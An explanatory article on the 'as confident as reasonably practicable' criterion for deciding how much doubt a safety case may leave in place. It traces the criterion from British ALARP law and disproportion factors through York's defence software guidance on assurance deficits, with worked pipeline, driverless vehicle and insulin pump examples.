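# As confident as reasonably practicable: when may doubt about a safety claim be left in place?

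## What do "reasonably practicable" and "assurance deficit" mean?

"As confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) is a criterion for deciding how much doubt may stay in a safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. Nuclear operators and defence suppliers have long written safety cases, and some AI developers now do too. Researchers at the University of York proposed ACARP in 2009, adapting the name from an older British rule, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ALARP requires whoever is responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. ACARP applies the same test to gaps in knowledge.

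The criterion combines an older legal rule about risk with "assurance deficit", an engineers' term for missing knowledge.

### The duty to reduce risk

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, treats that phrase and ALARP as the same test. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The owner is excused only on showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, and that the risk is insignificant by comparison. Lord Justice Tucker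 added that cost should weigh less as the risk grows.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning because the burden of proof falls on the duty holder (the person or body legally responsible for controlling the risk). In *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, HSE presumes that the duty holder will adopt a safety measure unless they can make the case for refusing it. In HSE's example, spending £1 million is obviously grossly disproportionate if it spares five employees bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE holds firms to the same standard whether or not they can afford the measure. It also tells its staff that accidents will sometimes happen even where the risk is ALARP, and that only stopping the activity would remove the risk altogether.

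How much a duty holder has to show depends on how large the risk is to begin with. HSE (1988) published guidelines on tolerable risk after Sir Frank Layfield recommended them in his report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE's framework now has three regions, and the pipeline operators' association UKOPA sets out the limits in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026):

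- **Unacceptable:** a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The activity may continue only for exceptional reasons.
- **Tolerable if ALARP:** anything between those limits and 1 in a million. The duty holder must show, for the particular case, that every reasonably practicable measure is in place.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million a year, which is comparable to the risks of everyday life. Following established codes and standards will usually do.

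Cost is weighed mainly in the middle region. Inspectors who follow HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* will not accept a cost-benefit calculation as a defence for an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering.

Most decisions never reach a calculation. Inspectors first compare what the duty holder does with recognised good practice, meaning the controls that the regulator already accepts as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. A firm that wants to do something else must show that its alternative works at least as well, and it cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) adds that good practice need not be the best available, which may go beyond what the law demands. It also says that good practice is regulatory policy with no legal force of its own, so a duty holder may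 depart from it and a court has the final say. Once good practice is in place, ONR's inspectors ask what more the duty holder could do and why it should not do it. They expect mainly qualitative answers, supported by figures.

For a new technology, there may be no good practice to compare with, or only some that partly applies. The duty holder then has to work from first principles, using numbers to weigh the risk directly against the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

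### How much is "grossly"?

To compare a risk with a cost, the analyst puts both in money. The benefit of a measure is the harm it should prevent, multiplied by a standard value for that harm. The measure counts as not reasonably practicable if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

where the disproportion factor is the multiple of the benefit that the cost must exceed before the duty holder may refuse. In a standard cost-benefit analysis the factor would be 1.

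No law fixes the factor, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it, and HSE has only rules of thumb. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE had submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous installations that HSE has since withdrawn, put the factor at 1 or perhaps 2 for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at 10 or more for risks bordering on unacceptable. UKOPA recommends 10 to pipeline operators who have not set their own value. The published figures run from about 1 to about 10 and rise with the risk, as Lord Justice Tucker's remark would suggest.

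The other number is the value of preventing a fatality. This is the value of small reductions in many people's risk of death that add up to one fewer expected death, not the price of a life. HSE took its 2001 benchmark of about £1 million from the government's appraisal of road schemes. The Department for Transport uses £1.75 million in 2010 prices and keeps its current appraisal values in its regularly updated *TAG data book* (2018). UKOPA uses £2.5 million, an unofficial value obtained by raising HSE's 2001 figure in line with retail prices.

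UKOPA illustrates the rule with worked examples that use fictional figures. In one, an operator has a gas pipeline under a suburb and could lay protective slabs over 100 metres of it. The slabs cost £125,000, or £3,125 a year over an assumed 40 years of life. They would cut the expected number of casualties (deaths or life-changing injuries) from 4.41 to 0.77 in every 10,000 years, a reduction of 0.000364 a year. At £2.5 million per casualty, that reduction is worth about £910 a year, so the cost is 3.4 times the benefit. The slabs would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP, with a factor of 10, the operator cannot refuse them on cost.

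In a second example, the operator of a rural pipeline could replace 300 metres of it with thick-walled pipe. This would cost £25,000 a year and prevent harm worth about £1,000 a year. The ratio of cost to benefit is 24.9, so the operator may refuse. Laying slabs over the same 300 metres has a ratio of 10.1, which UKOPA calls borderline, and it advises the operator to recheck every assumption before deciding. That is sensible, because raising the value of preventing a fatality from £2.5 million to £2.54 million would bring the ratio below 10.

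Somebody also has to estimate the risk, and small doubts about that estimate matter much more than a £40,000 difference in the value of a fatality. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth only £9,283 at 2003 values, so with a factor of 10 the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the ceiling would be about £930,000. An error of that size is plausible, because HSE's withdrawn note put the uncertainty in such frequencies at "an order of magnitude or more".

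British practice makes some allowance for uncertain risk estimates. HSE regards the rising disproportion factor as partial compensation for imprecise figures, while noting that the greatest uncertainties generally attach to rare events with severe consequences. It expects duty holders to vary their inputs and check whether the conclusion still holds. Where the benefit of a measure is too uncertain to assess at all, UKOPA tells operators to apply the precautionary principle, under which lack of certainty does not excuse inaction. These are ways to decide on a safeguard when the risk estimate is uncertain. A safety case addresses the separate question of whether to believe the estimate.

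### Why evidence leaves doubt

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from a 2007 Ministry of Defence standard, which defines one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case for a machine in a factory therefore does not carry over to the same machine in a hospital.

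The argument consists of claims, which are true-or-false statements that the author sets out to support. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of a hypothetical insulin pump, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The claims below it are about each hazard, for instance that the designers have dealt adequately with the risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) or of electric shock. The author keeps dividing claims into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test report, to support it directly.

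The evidence rarely proves the claim. Suppose the pump's dosing software has passed every test. Hawkins and colleagues list several ways in which the claim "the software computes the right dose" could still be false, and three of them show how different such doubts can be:

- **The tests did not cover enough.** The software may fail in some combination of settings that nobody tried.
- **The test oracle was faulty.** The oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct, often a second program or a table of expected answers. If it contains the same mistake as the software, a wrong dose passes.
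- **The testers had the wrong version.** The results may be perfectly sound and describe a program that is not the one in the pump.

More testing helps with the first of these if the new tests reach conditions that the old ones missed. It doesn't help with the second if the new tests use the same oracle. Checking version records would help with the third more than another month of tests would.

Hawkins and colleagues call any knowledge gap that prevents total confidence in a claim an *assurance deficit*, where assurance means justified confidence that the claim is true. The gap may be in the test evidence, the list of hazards or even a definition. If the list of hazards is incomplete, the safety case could deal with every hazard on it and still miss the one that hurts somebody. The pump's safety case has a possible gap in its definitions, because it distinguishes doses that the patient commands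 from doses that the patient does not, and some modern pumps take instructions over Bluetooth. Until the author settles which kind of dose results when an attacker sends the instruction, a reader cannot tell whether the case covers the attack.

A system can have an assurance deficit without having a fault. For example, developers may claim that a program will always return a value when nobody has run the analysis that would reveal an infinite loop. The missing analysis is the deficit, even if the program has no such loop. The analysis could support the claim or refute it.

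An assurance deficit is also different from chance. Engineers often separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could reduce, from chance variation, which would remain even with perfect knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues do not make this distinction, but a "knowledge gap" is epistemic. At the chemical plant, a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year describes chance, because even someone who knew the rate was exactly right could not say whether the plant would explode next year. Doubt about whether 1 in 100,000 is the right rate is epistemic.

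The two mix because chance affects what a limited amount of evidence can teach. Suppose the dosing software passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in use. A program that fails 3 times in 1,000 on average would still pass all of them about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). The clean run therefore makes a failure rate much above 3 in 1,000 hard to believe, but leaves lower rates open. Ten thousand clean tests would lower that figure to about 3 in 10,000. This reasoning assumes that the oracle was right, that the testers had the right version and that the random draw resembled use. If any of those is in doubt, the statistical bound understates the engineers' uncertainty.

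Some safety cases separate the argument for confidence from the argument for safety. Hawkins and colleagues recommend this because a combined argument tends to grow until its weak points are hard to find.

Hawkins and colleagues' confidence argument for the pump even considers whether a commercial word processor might have corrupted the design document. They answer that no such fault has been reported in the field, and that testing and analysis of the pump itself would reveal an error in the document. A sceptic could then question the quality of those tests, and then the people who checked them. Hawkins and colleagues concede that one could often keep producing evidence forever, each time for a little more confidence. UKOPA gives much the same reason for ALARP, which is that a duty holder could spend unlimited time and money pursuing zero risk, so the law has to set a limit.

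## Where did the criterion come from, and what does it say?

In 2007 the British Ministry of Defence required its suppliers to argue that their systems were safe and to support the argument with evidence, but gave them no way to tell when they had enough. In response, researchers at York, whom the ministry was paying to write guidance on software, proposed ACARP in 2009, a test modelled on ALARP.

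### A requirement with no stopping point

The requirement is in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4, which applied to suppliers through their contracts. Earlier defence standards had prescribed methods, but in Issue 4 the ministry stated what suppliers had to show and let them decide how. This left a gap in the guidance on software. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that the ministry had declared its older software standard, 00-55, obsolete in April 2005, and that people expected 00-56 to provide the guidance instead.

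Issue 4 has one clause on the amount of evidence: "The argument shall be commensurate with the potential risk posed by the system". This implies that flight controls need a stronger argument than a galley oven, but it doesn't specify how much stronger. If one supplier ran 1,000 clean tests of its software and another ran 10,000, both could claim to comply. An assessor who thought 1,000 too few couldn't use the clause to show that. The ministry also wanted people to keep trying to refute the safety case throughout the system's life by looking for counter-evidence (evidence that would undermine a claim), and that search has no natural end either.

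The gap caused trouble on real projects. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, February 2010) gives the example of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software were safe. ("SoBP" is short for Standard of Best Practice.) The ministry gave the Software Systems Engineering Initiative at York the job of supplying guidance. Its remit covered everything that software contributes to the safety of a system, including off-the-shelf software and software written to civil aviation standards and then put to military use.

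The guidance was for both developers, who needed to know how to build a convincing argument and how to justify stopping, and assessors, who needed grounds for accepting or rejecting the argument. A rule that only covered when developers could stop would have been of little use to the ministry as a buyer.

### From "practical" to "practicable"

The name predates the guidance. Menon, Hawkins and McDermid (2009) used the phrase "As Confident As Reasonably Practical" in *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a paper for a symposium in Brighton in early February 2009. They proposed a framework for assessing how much assurance a piece of evidence gives to a claim, and called the question of whether the evidence is sufficient one of the subtlest in building a safety argument.

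In the overview a year later, the last word became "Practicable", as in the 1974 Act. In ordinary English, a practical measure is sensible or convenient, while a practicable measure is one that can be carried out. "Reasonably practicable" is also the phrase that the Court of Appeal interpreted in *Edwards*, so the corrected name carries sixty years of legal meaning, though the York researchers may not have intended all of it.

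The guidance itself, the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software*, came between the two papers and is dated 24 August 2009. It has a managerial strand, on the decisions a project must take, and a technical strand, on how to build the argument. Menon and colleagues summarise both in their overview.

On the technical side, they expect a software safety argument to show four things:

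- **Validity:** the safety requirements placed on the software are complete and accurate.
- **Satisfaction:** the software meets them.
- **Traceability:** each requirement leads up to a hazard of the whole system and down into the design and the code.
- **Quality:** the software and the way it was developed are sound enough for a reader to trust the evidence. The software must not divide by zero, for example, and the team must have kept track of versions.

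The researchers also supplied a catalogue of argument patterns, which are reusable outlines that a developer fills in with the claims and evidence for a particular system. One pattern is for arguing that the remaining assurance deficits are acceptable.

The term ACARP appears only once in the overview, in the last sentence before the conclusions, where Menon and colleagues write that the approach "could be considered to help establish" a claimed risk position that is ACARP. They use the term to describe a method they have already set out, and the method does not depend on it.

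### The rule and its three classes

Menon and colleagues hold that some uncertainty about software is always present and that engineers often leave it implicit. Under their method, the developer must identify each deficit, judge its impact, and then either address it or explain why it can stay. A deficit's impact is how far it could undermine the safety position claimed in the case. This depends on how important the affected claim is to the whole argument and how much the missing information matters to that claim.

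They then sort deficits into three classes taken from the ALARP framework as the railway company Railtrack set it out in 2000.

| Class of deficit | Impact on the claimed safety position | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Too high to justify under any circumstances | Reduce the deficit, whatever that costs, or change the system or its use |
| Potentially tolerable | Too high to call negligible, but not necessarily intolerable | Address the deficit, unless the cost of doing so is out of proportion |
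| Broadly acceptable | Negligible | Make no further effort |

The developer must explicitly justify any remaining deficit, whatever its class. Cost is a consideration only in the middle row. The word "potentially" matters there because a deficit in that class is acceptable only if the developer shows that the cost of dealing with it would be out of proportion. The greater the deficit's impact, the more the developer should expect to spend.

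The same gap in knowledge can fall into any of the three classes, depending on the system. *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) applies the York patterns to a prototype driverless all-terrain vehicle from BAE Systems. The vehicle follows a route by satellite navigation. If it loses the signal, it estimates its position from motion sensors, and the error in that estimate can grow without limit. Under the requirements, the vehicle must stop if the signal is missing for more than 30 seconds. Until then it plans its own path at a level of risk nobody had specified, and the motion sensors become unreliable if it skids.

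Suppose the developers never find out how far the vehicle can stray in those 30 seconds. If it only crawls across an empty test range, that deficit is probably negligible. If it drives at speed among soldiers on foot, the deficit could well be intolerable. On a track with occasional traffic, the deficit might fall in the middle class, and the developers would then have to consider the cost of skid trials. For this reason, Menon and colleagues refuse to certify any argument pattern as sufficient on its own. A list of approved evidence could not have distinguished between these three uses of the vehicle, though it would have been easier to use, and some other standards do prescribe evidence according to how critical the software is.

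York's scheme is stricter at the top than HSE's three regions of risk. HSE lets an activity with an unacceptable risk continue for exceptional reasons, whereas Menon and colleagues make no exception for an intolerable deficit. York's scheme is also much vaguer, because HSE's regions have numerical limits, such as a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death for a worker, and the overview gives none for deficits. Two competent assessors could agree on every fact about the vehicle and still disagree about whether the unmeasured drift is intolerable, and no calculation could settle the disagreement.

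The overview is also inconsistent about what counts as a deficit. In one passage Menon and colleagues say there is a deficit when a safety case does not provide *sufficient* assurance, and in another they count any residual uncertainty as a deficit. Under the first definition, an acceptable deficit is close to a contradiction. The three classes depend on the second definition, which Hawkins and colleagues settled on in 2011.

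The managerial strand gives the rule some force. Managers review the safety argument repeatedly during development, and the outcome depends on whether it has a deficit that nobody has justified. If there is none, work proceeds. If there is one but the team has identified further work that will justify it, development can continue with that work added to the plan. Sometimes the team has to repeat earlier steps. If nobody has a strategy for reducing the deficit far enough, the project leaves normal development and enters what York calls the containment phase.

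The team cannot carry on unchanged in that phase. It can add assurance work that was not in the original plan. If the project's constraints rule that out, it can continue only by managing the risk elsewhere in the system, with approval from the other developers whose parts are affected. For example, it could add a hardware backup for software that it cannot show to be reliable. If the doubt is serious enough to make all later work worthless, the team must halt development until it has reduced the doubt. If none of these is possible, the team must consider changing the circumstances in which the software will operate. The software can be accepted only after its safety argument has been judged acceptable.

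Under York's guidance, a tight budget can excuse missing evidence only if something else makes up for it. This is more lenient than HSE's position on safety measures, where a firm's inability to pay is irrelevant, but the requirement for a substitute safeguard removes much of the difference.

The interim standard covers the period from bid assessment to initial acceptance, but not the years in service. Menon and colleagues planned further work on that phase. The omission is awkward for a criterion about missing knowledge, because much of that knowledge emerges during operation.

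### Out of proportion to what, and by how much?

The overview contains two versions of the cost test. In the passage that introduces safety cases, a developer may leave a deficit in place if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to the *benefit* of doing so. In the technical section, the cost is compared with the *impact of not* addressing the deficit.

The two versions differ whenever new evidence would settle only part of the doubt. In the driverless vehicle example, suppose the team will have to fit extra safeguards costing £100,000 if the drift stays unmeasured. A £60,000 skid trial would answer some of the open questions and reduce that cost by £20,000. The trial would then cost three times its benefit, but only 0.6 times the impact of leaving the deficit alone. The developer could argue for refusing the trial under the first version, but not under the second. (These figures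 are invented.)

The first version is the better rule because a trial's value depends on what it would change. The second version could require a developer to pay for a trial that would reveal almost nothing, if the deficit were serious. ALARP also compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm that safeguard would prevent, not with the whole hazard.

Neither version contains the word "grossly". British law requires *gross* disproportion, with published factors of up to about 10, but "out of proportion" on its own could mean a factor not much above 1. The skid trial costs three times its benefit, so a developer who reads the test as an ordinary comparison of cost and benefit can skip it. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to run the trial at any price up to £200,000.

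There are reasons to read "grossly" into the rule. Menon and colleagues present their approach as similar to ALARP, copy its three classes and put "reasonably practicable" in the name, and in British law those words already imply the gross disproportion test. They also expect developers to spend more as the impact rises, but this is weaker support than it seems because it would hold under any factor. Even at a factor of 1, doubling the benefit doubles the sum that a developer must be ready to spend. Under ALARP the factor itself also rises with the risk, and the overview has no equivalent.

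However, the overview describes guidance on a contractual standard, and no statute requires anyone to be as confident as reasonably practicable. A supplier could fairly say that it had agreed to wording that requires proportion, not gross disproportion.

The stronger reading still makes more sense. HSE treats its rising factor partly as compensation for imprecise figures. Estimates of the value of missing knowledge are likely to be at least as imprecise as estimates of a known risk, so it would be odd to drop the compensation for them. A developer who relies on the weaker reading should at least say so in the safety case, because a reader who sees "reasonably practicable" will assume the stronger one.

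Hawkins and Kelly, who also co-wrote the overview, changed the test again in their 2011 paper on clear safety arguments, written with two colleagues in Virginia. They use neither the name ACARP nor the three classes. They still cite ALARP as a widely accepted idea and still hold that somebody must judge when a deficit is tolerable, but the developer must now show that the effort *spent* on a deficit reflects the risk associated with it.

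This differs slightly from ALARP, which concerns what more the duty holder could reasonably do, not how much effort has already been spent. A team might spend a year and a great deal of money on simulations of the vehicle's drift and learn very little, because the simulated ground is nothing like real mud. Its effort would still reflect the risk. But there may be a two-day trial on real mud that would settle the matter, and under the 2010 rule the team could not refuse it on grounds of cost. Hawkins and colleagues probably did not intend to excuse the team from such a trial, since they also require an argument that the remaining uncertainty is too small to cause concern. Taken literally, though, their sentence gives credit for spending even when it achieves little, and the 2010 wording is the better guide to what a developer should do next.

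### What became of the name

ACARP never became a standard term as ALARP did. By 2011 Hawkins, one of the three researchers who introduced it, was co-writing a paper on assurance deficits that did not use it. The first paper on the subject, *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, has only 19 citations in Scopus, and some of those may refer to its general vocabulary for discussing evidence rather than to ACARP.

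The guidance around the name did not solve the ministry's problem either. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* describes guidance on software through 00-56 as having "proved elusive", despite several attempts to give the ministry material that would help its suppliers. The abstract does not list these attempts, but they presumably include York's interim standard, which was written for this purpose. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards, presumably because engineers wanted something more definite than an instruction to be proportionate. The ministry wanted more clarity and consistency in how it bought software, and decided to bring 00-55 back.

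The Ministry of Defence's later standards apply the reasonable-practicability test only to risk, as the law does, without York's extension of it to gaps in knowledge. *Defence Standard 00-056 Part 1 Issue 8* applies gross disproportion to further reductions in risk, and *Defence Standard 00-056 Part 2 Issue 6* applies ALARP to risk to life.

The ministry has used a flat rule for at least one kind of gap. A Ministry of Defence leaflet (2014) covers software that supposedly cannot contribute to any credible hazard. If the software's requirements change, or if someone uses it in a way or a place that the original argument did not cover, the claim that it is harmless lapses, and the user should stop using it until somebody has assessed the risk. The rule applies regardless of what the assessment would cost. It is cruder than ACARP, but an officer with no training in safety arguments can follow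 it.

The leaflet also relies on five principles for the integrity of programmable elements, which are software and other programmable parts. Work at the University of York had been moving towards principles too. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins and Kelly, 2012) set out five assurance principles for defence software, along with criteria for sufficient evidence, so that suppliers would know in detail what the ministry expected. The university later singled out these principles as having shaped national and international standards. It did so in describing the influence of its safety research between 2013 and 2020 for a national assessment of universities.

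York's argument patterns have also lasted. The York researchers applied them to an aircraft's avionics software as well as to the driverless vehicle, and reported that the patterns helped developers find deficits but were hard for newcomers to apply. For the trials, they wanted the patterns to be easy to understand, flexible and focused on hazards, and readers to be able to judge easily whether the resulting argument was sufficient. None of these aims involves cost, so the trials are evidence that the patterns help people notice gaps in their knowledge, but not that anyone can weigh those gaps against money as ACARP requires. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, still hosts the patterns in its online catalogue, in much the same words as in 2009, with a warning that some of the material needs updating to the current notation.

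## How is a deficit judged, step by step?

York's procedure comes from two papers. In 2010 Menon and colleagues described how to judge a deficit's impact, and in 2011 Hawkins and colleagues described how to argue that a deficit can stay. Together they give a developer six steps:

1. Name the deficit and the claim it touches.
2. Judge how much the safety argument depends on that claim.
3. Judge how far the missing information could change confidence in the claim.
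4. Combine the two judgements into an impact, and class the deficit as intolerable, potentially tolerable or broadly acceptable.
5. List the ways to treat the deficit and what each would cost.
6. Treat the deficit, or write down why it can stay.

Suppose the missing loop analysis mentioned earlier is for the insulin pump's dosing software, which the developers claim always returns a dose.

### Naming the deficit

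A deficit has to be stated specifically before anyone can judge it. "The software might be wrong" is too vague, but "Nobody has checked whether the dosing routine can loop forever" describes a particular gap and makes it clear which claim is in doubt.

Menon and colleagues look for gaps by reviewing the author's decisions about how to word a claim, how to divide it, what to assume and what evidence to cite. Each decision leaves something out. Hawkins and colleagues add that an author can go wrong in three ways. The smaller claims may not be enough to establish the larger one, as when a pump is still unsafe after the designers have dealt with every listed hazard. The background information may be wrong, as when the list of hazards is incomplete. Or the evidence may not support the claim.

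In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly suggest addressing doubts about evidence by asking whether this type of evidence could ever support the claim, whether this particular item does, and whether that item is trustworthy. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. So even a perfect test report would leave some doubt about infinite loops in the pump, and the developers should consider another type of evidence before ordering more tests.

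Hawkins and Kelly assess whether an item of evidence is trustworthy using a method borrowed from hazard studies of process plants. The analyst applies a guide word, such as "less" or "other than", to each input to the work that produced the evidence. For example, applying "less" to the testers suggests that they may not have been competent enough, and applying "other than" to the test cases leads to the faulty oracle described earlier.

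The search for doubts could go on indefinitely. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, tells developers to concentrate on doubts that could threaten the case and not to collect trivial ones. This advice is sensible, but developers who follow it have to judge each doubt's impact roughly before the formal assessment of impact begins.

### Judging its impact

Menon and colleagues start by considering how important the claim is. A claim is more important if it concerns a component that does more to reduce risk. Their example is a voter, which compares the outputs of several duplicate channels and passes on the answer most of them give. Claims about the voter need more confidence than claims about a component that does less to reduce risk.

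The importance of the claim that the pump's software always returns a dose depends on what happens when the software fails to return one. If the pump keeps delivering insulin at the last rate, the patient could be in serious danger. If a separate timer stops the pump and sounds an alarm, the claim matters much less.

Hawkins and Kelly made this judgement more definite in their 2012 framework for defence suppliers. They sort software into four levels of criticality, by the severity of the potential harm and the software's contribution to it, and describe how much doubt may remain at each level. At the low level, the remaining doubt may allow for a breach of a safety requirement, but not in normal operation. At the medium level, it may allow for a breach only in exceptional circumstances that the supplier has defined. At the high level, the supplier must have taken "all reasonably practicable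 steps", and any remaining doubt must be unlikely to lead to a breach. At the critical level, there must be no doubt.

If some uncertainty about software is always present, as the same researchers say elsewhere, nobody can meet that last condition. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) show how far short the evidence can fall. The most critical civil aviation software corresponds to a failure rate of one in a billion per flying hour, but statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate only rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per hour. They cite an estimate that testing down to one in a billion would take 114,155 years. Developers of such software therefore have to rely heavily on other kinds of evidence, each with its own limits, and somebody still has to decide whether the remaining doubt is tolerable.

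After weighing the claim, the developers judge how much the missing information matters to it. Menon and colleagues describe this as the extent to which the information might *increase* confidence, but the information might also reduce it. In an invented example, the developers are 95% sure that the dosing routine cannot loop forever, and the analysis always clears a sound routine but misses one faulty routine in ten. A clean result would raise their confidence to about 99.5%, a gain of less than five points. But there is also a 4.5% chance that the analysis finds a loop, which would show that the claim is false. A developer who counts only the possible gain will conclude that the analysis is hardly worth running, and will see less value in it the more confident they already are.

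Elsewhere, Menon and colleagues do acknowledge that filling a gap may turn up counter-evidence. They also suggest learning from other projects. If another manufacturer's pump harmed patients because its software hung, that harm indicates how serious the same gap could be here.

Menon and colleagues give no formula for combining the two judgements. Presumably a deficit has a high impact when the claim matters a lot and the missing information could overturn it, and a low impact if either condition is not met. If the pump has no timer and the dosing code is long and tangled, the missing analysis could be an intolerable deficit. If there is a reliable timer and the routine is 20 lines long with no loops, the deficit is probably negligible. Most real cases will be less clear, and Menon and colleagues advise developers who cannot form a judgement to find an expert who can.

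### Four ways to treat a deficit

Hawkins and colleagues list four treatments. In the pump they might look like this:

| Treatment | Example | Do the developers learn whether the software can loop forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the design | Fit a separate timer that stops the pump if the software fails to respond | No |
| Change the operation | Allow the pump only on wards where nurses check blood sugar every hour | Not at first |
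| Change the safety argument | Add an independent source of evidence, or narrow the claim | Only if new evidence comes with the change |
| Gather more evidence | Run the missing analysis | Yes, as far as the analysis is reliable |

A timer makes it matter less whether the software always returns a dose. The developers are no more confident that it does, but they have more reason to believe that the pump is safe, which is what the safety case is meant to show. This may well be the better outcome, since a patient gains more from a working timer than from a report that the software probably won't hang. However, the timer adds claims that can have deficits too, such as that it will act in time and that a fault that stops the software won't also stop the timer.

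Hawkins and Kelly point out that new evidence helps the argument only if it can do something the old evidence cannot. Narrowing the claim needs more care. The developers could replace "the software always returns a dose" with "the software returns a dose whenever the glucose reading is in the normal range". That is easier to support, but the argument for the larger claim above it must then cover abnormal readings in some other way. Hawkins and Kelly warn about this knock-on effect and expect that, in practice, authors will mostly change the assumptions behind a claim. If nobody checks the larger claim, the deficit disappears from the safety case even though the pump has not changed.

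People can learn more about a system's risks while its use is restricted. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* recommends relaxing restrictions as experience shows that the risk is lower than people feared. This works only if restricted use provides evidence about wider use. A year on hospital wards would reveal little about how the pump behaves at home, where patients skip meals, go running and have no nurse to notice a mistake.

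The same guidance leaves out changing the argument and lists accepting the risk as the fourth strategy. Unlike the other strategies, acceptance changes neither the pump nor what anyone knows about it. For a deficit in the middle class, developers can accept the risk only after comparing the cost of the other options and the assurance each would add, and only if they can show that none would add enough to justify its cost. They then have to write the justification.

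### Two grounds for leaving a deficit in place

Hawkins and colleagues offer an argument pattern for this purpose. Someone using it first gives positive reasons to believe the assertion, then argues that the search for deficits was adequate and, finally, that each remaining deficit is acceptable. A deficit may be called acceptable either because filling the gap would probably turn up no counter-evidence, or because the rest of the safety argument would hold even if it did.

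Counter-evidence can weaken a claim without showing that it is false. Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, which supports the opposite conclusion, from an undercutting challenge, which breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. An infinite loop in the software would rebut the claim that it always returns a dose. If the testers had the wrong version, that would be an undercutting challenge, because the claim might still be true but the tests would no longer be a reason to believe it. An author who says that counter-evidence is unlikely should have considered both kinds.

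Hawkins and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an author needs both grounds. They mark the choice "at least 1-of-2" in the diagram of the pattern, but say in the text that the author shows both for each deficit. In the pump example they say "we need to consider both", which is weaker than having to establish both.

Insensitivity alone can be enough. If an independent device limits every dose to a safe amount, and there is good evidence that the device works, it hardly matters how likely the dosing software is to set too high a dose.

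Unlikelihood can't be judged on its own, because how unlikely is enough depends on what is at stake. A 1 in 100 chance that the software can hang may be acceptable if the pump would then stop and sound an alarm, but not if it would kill the patient. The author therefore has to judge sensitivity even when the justification mentions only unlikelihood. It would be better to require both judgements in writing, and to let a very favourable answer on one make up for a poor answer on the other.

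Developers are also badly placed to judge whether counter-evidence is likely, since they want there to be none. Hawkins cites Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of the RAF's Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers", and that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Hawkins recommends that developers look for ways their own argument could fail each time they add a level to it. Independent reviewers, who may know of counter-evidence from elsewhere, then do the same. He also recommends recording the challenges and the answers. A reader assessing the claim that counter-evidence is unlikely can then see whether anybody looked for it.

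### The word processor and the patient

Hawkins and colleagues apply the pattern to the claim that the insulin pump's design document accurately describes the pump. One doubt is that the word processor may have corrupted the document. The other is that a patient may have altered the pump, so that the document no longer describes it. They argue on both grounds in each case.

For the word processor, they cite the absence of reported deficiencies. They presumably mean faults that silently change a document's contents, since it is hard to believe that any large commercial program has no reported deficiencies at all. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence, because many people use the program and someone whose figures had changed would have good reason to complain. It isn't proof, because field experience cannot guarantee that users have met every relevant error, as Hawkins and Kelly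 note for software generally. A fault might affect only an unusual kind of table that the pump's designers happened to use.

Their argument for insensitivity is that testing and analysis of the pump would reveal the error. This holds only if the testers know the right answer from another source. Suppose a lost decimal point changes the maximum dose in the document from 2.5 units to 25. The programmers build the pump to deliver up to 25 units, and the testers take their expected results from the same table. The pump would then pass its tests with a maximum dose ten times too high.

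In his 2025 version of the example, Hawkins replaces this with the broader doubt that the document may not match the pump as manufactured. He argues in reply that qualified engineers wrote the document, someone independent reviewed it, and the organisation manages its documents rigorously. These are reasons to think the document was written carefully, but they don't show that the factory built the pump as described. Habli and colleagues similarly object to standards that prescribe how to develop software, because a good process does not necessarily lead to a good product. Comparing a few pumps from the production line with the document would address the doubt more directly.

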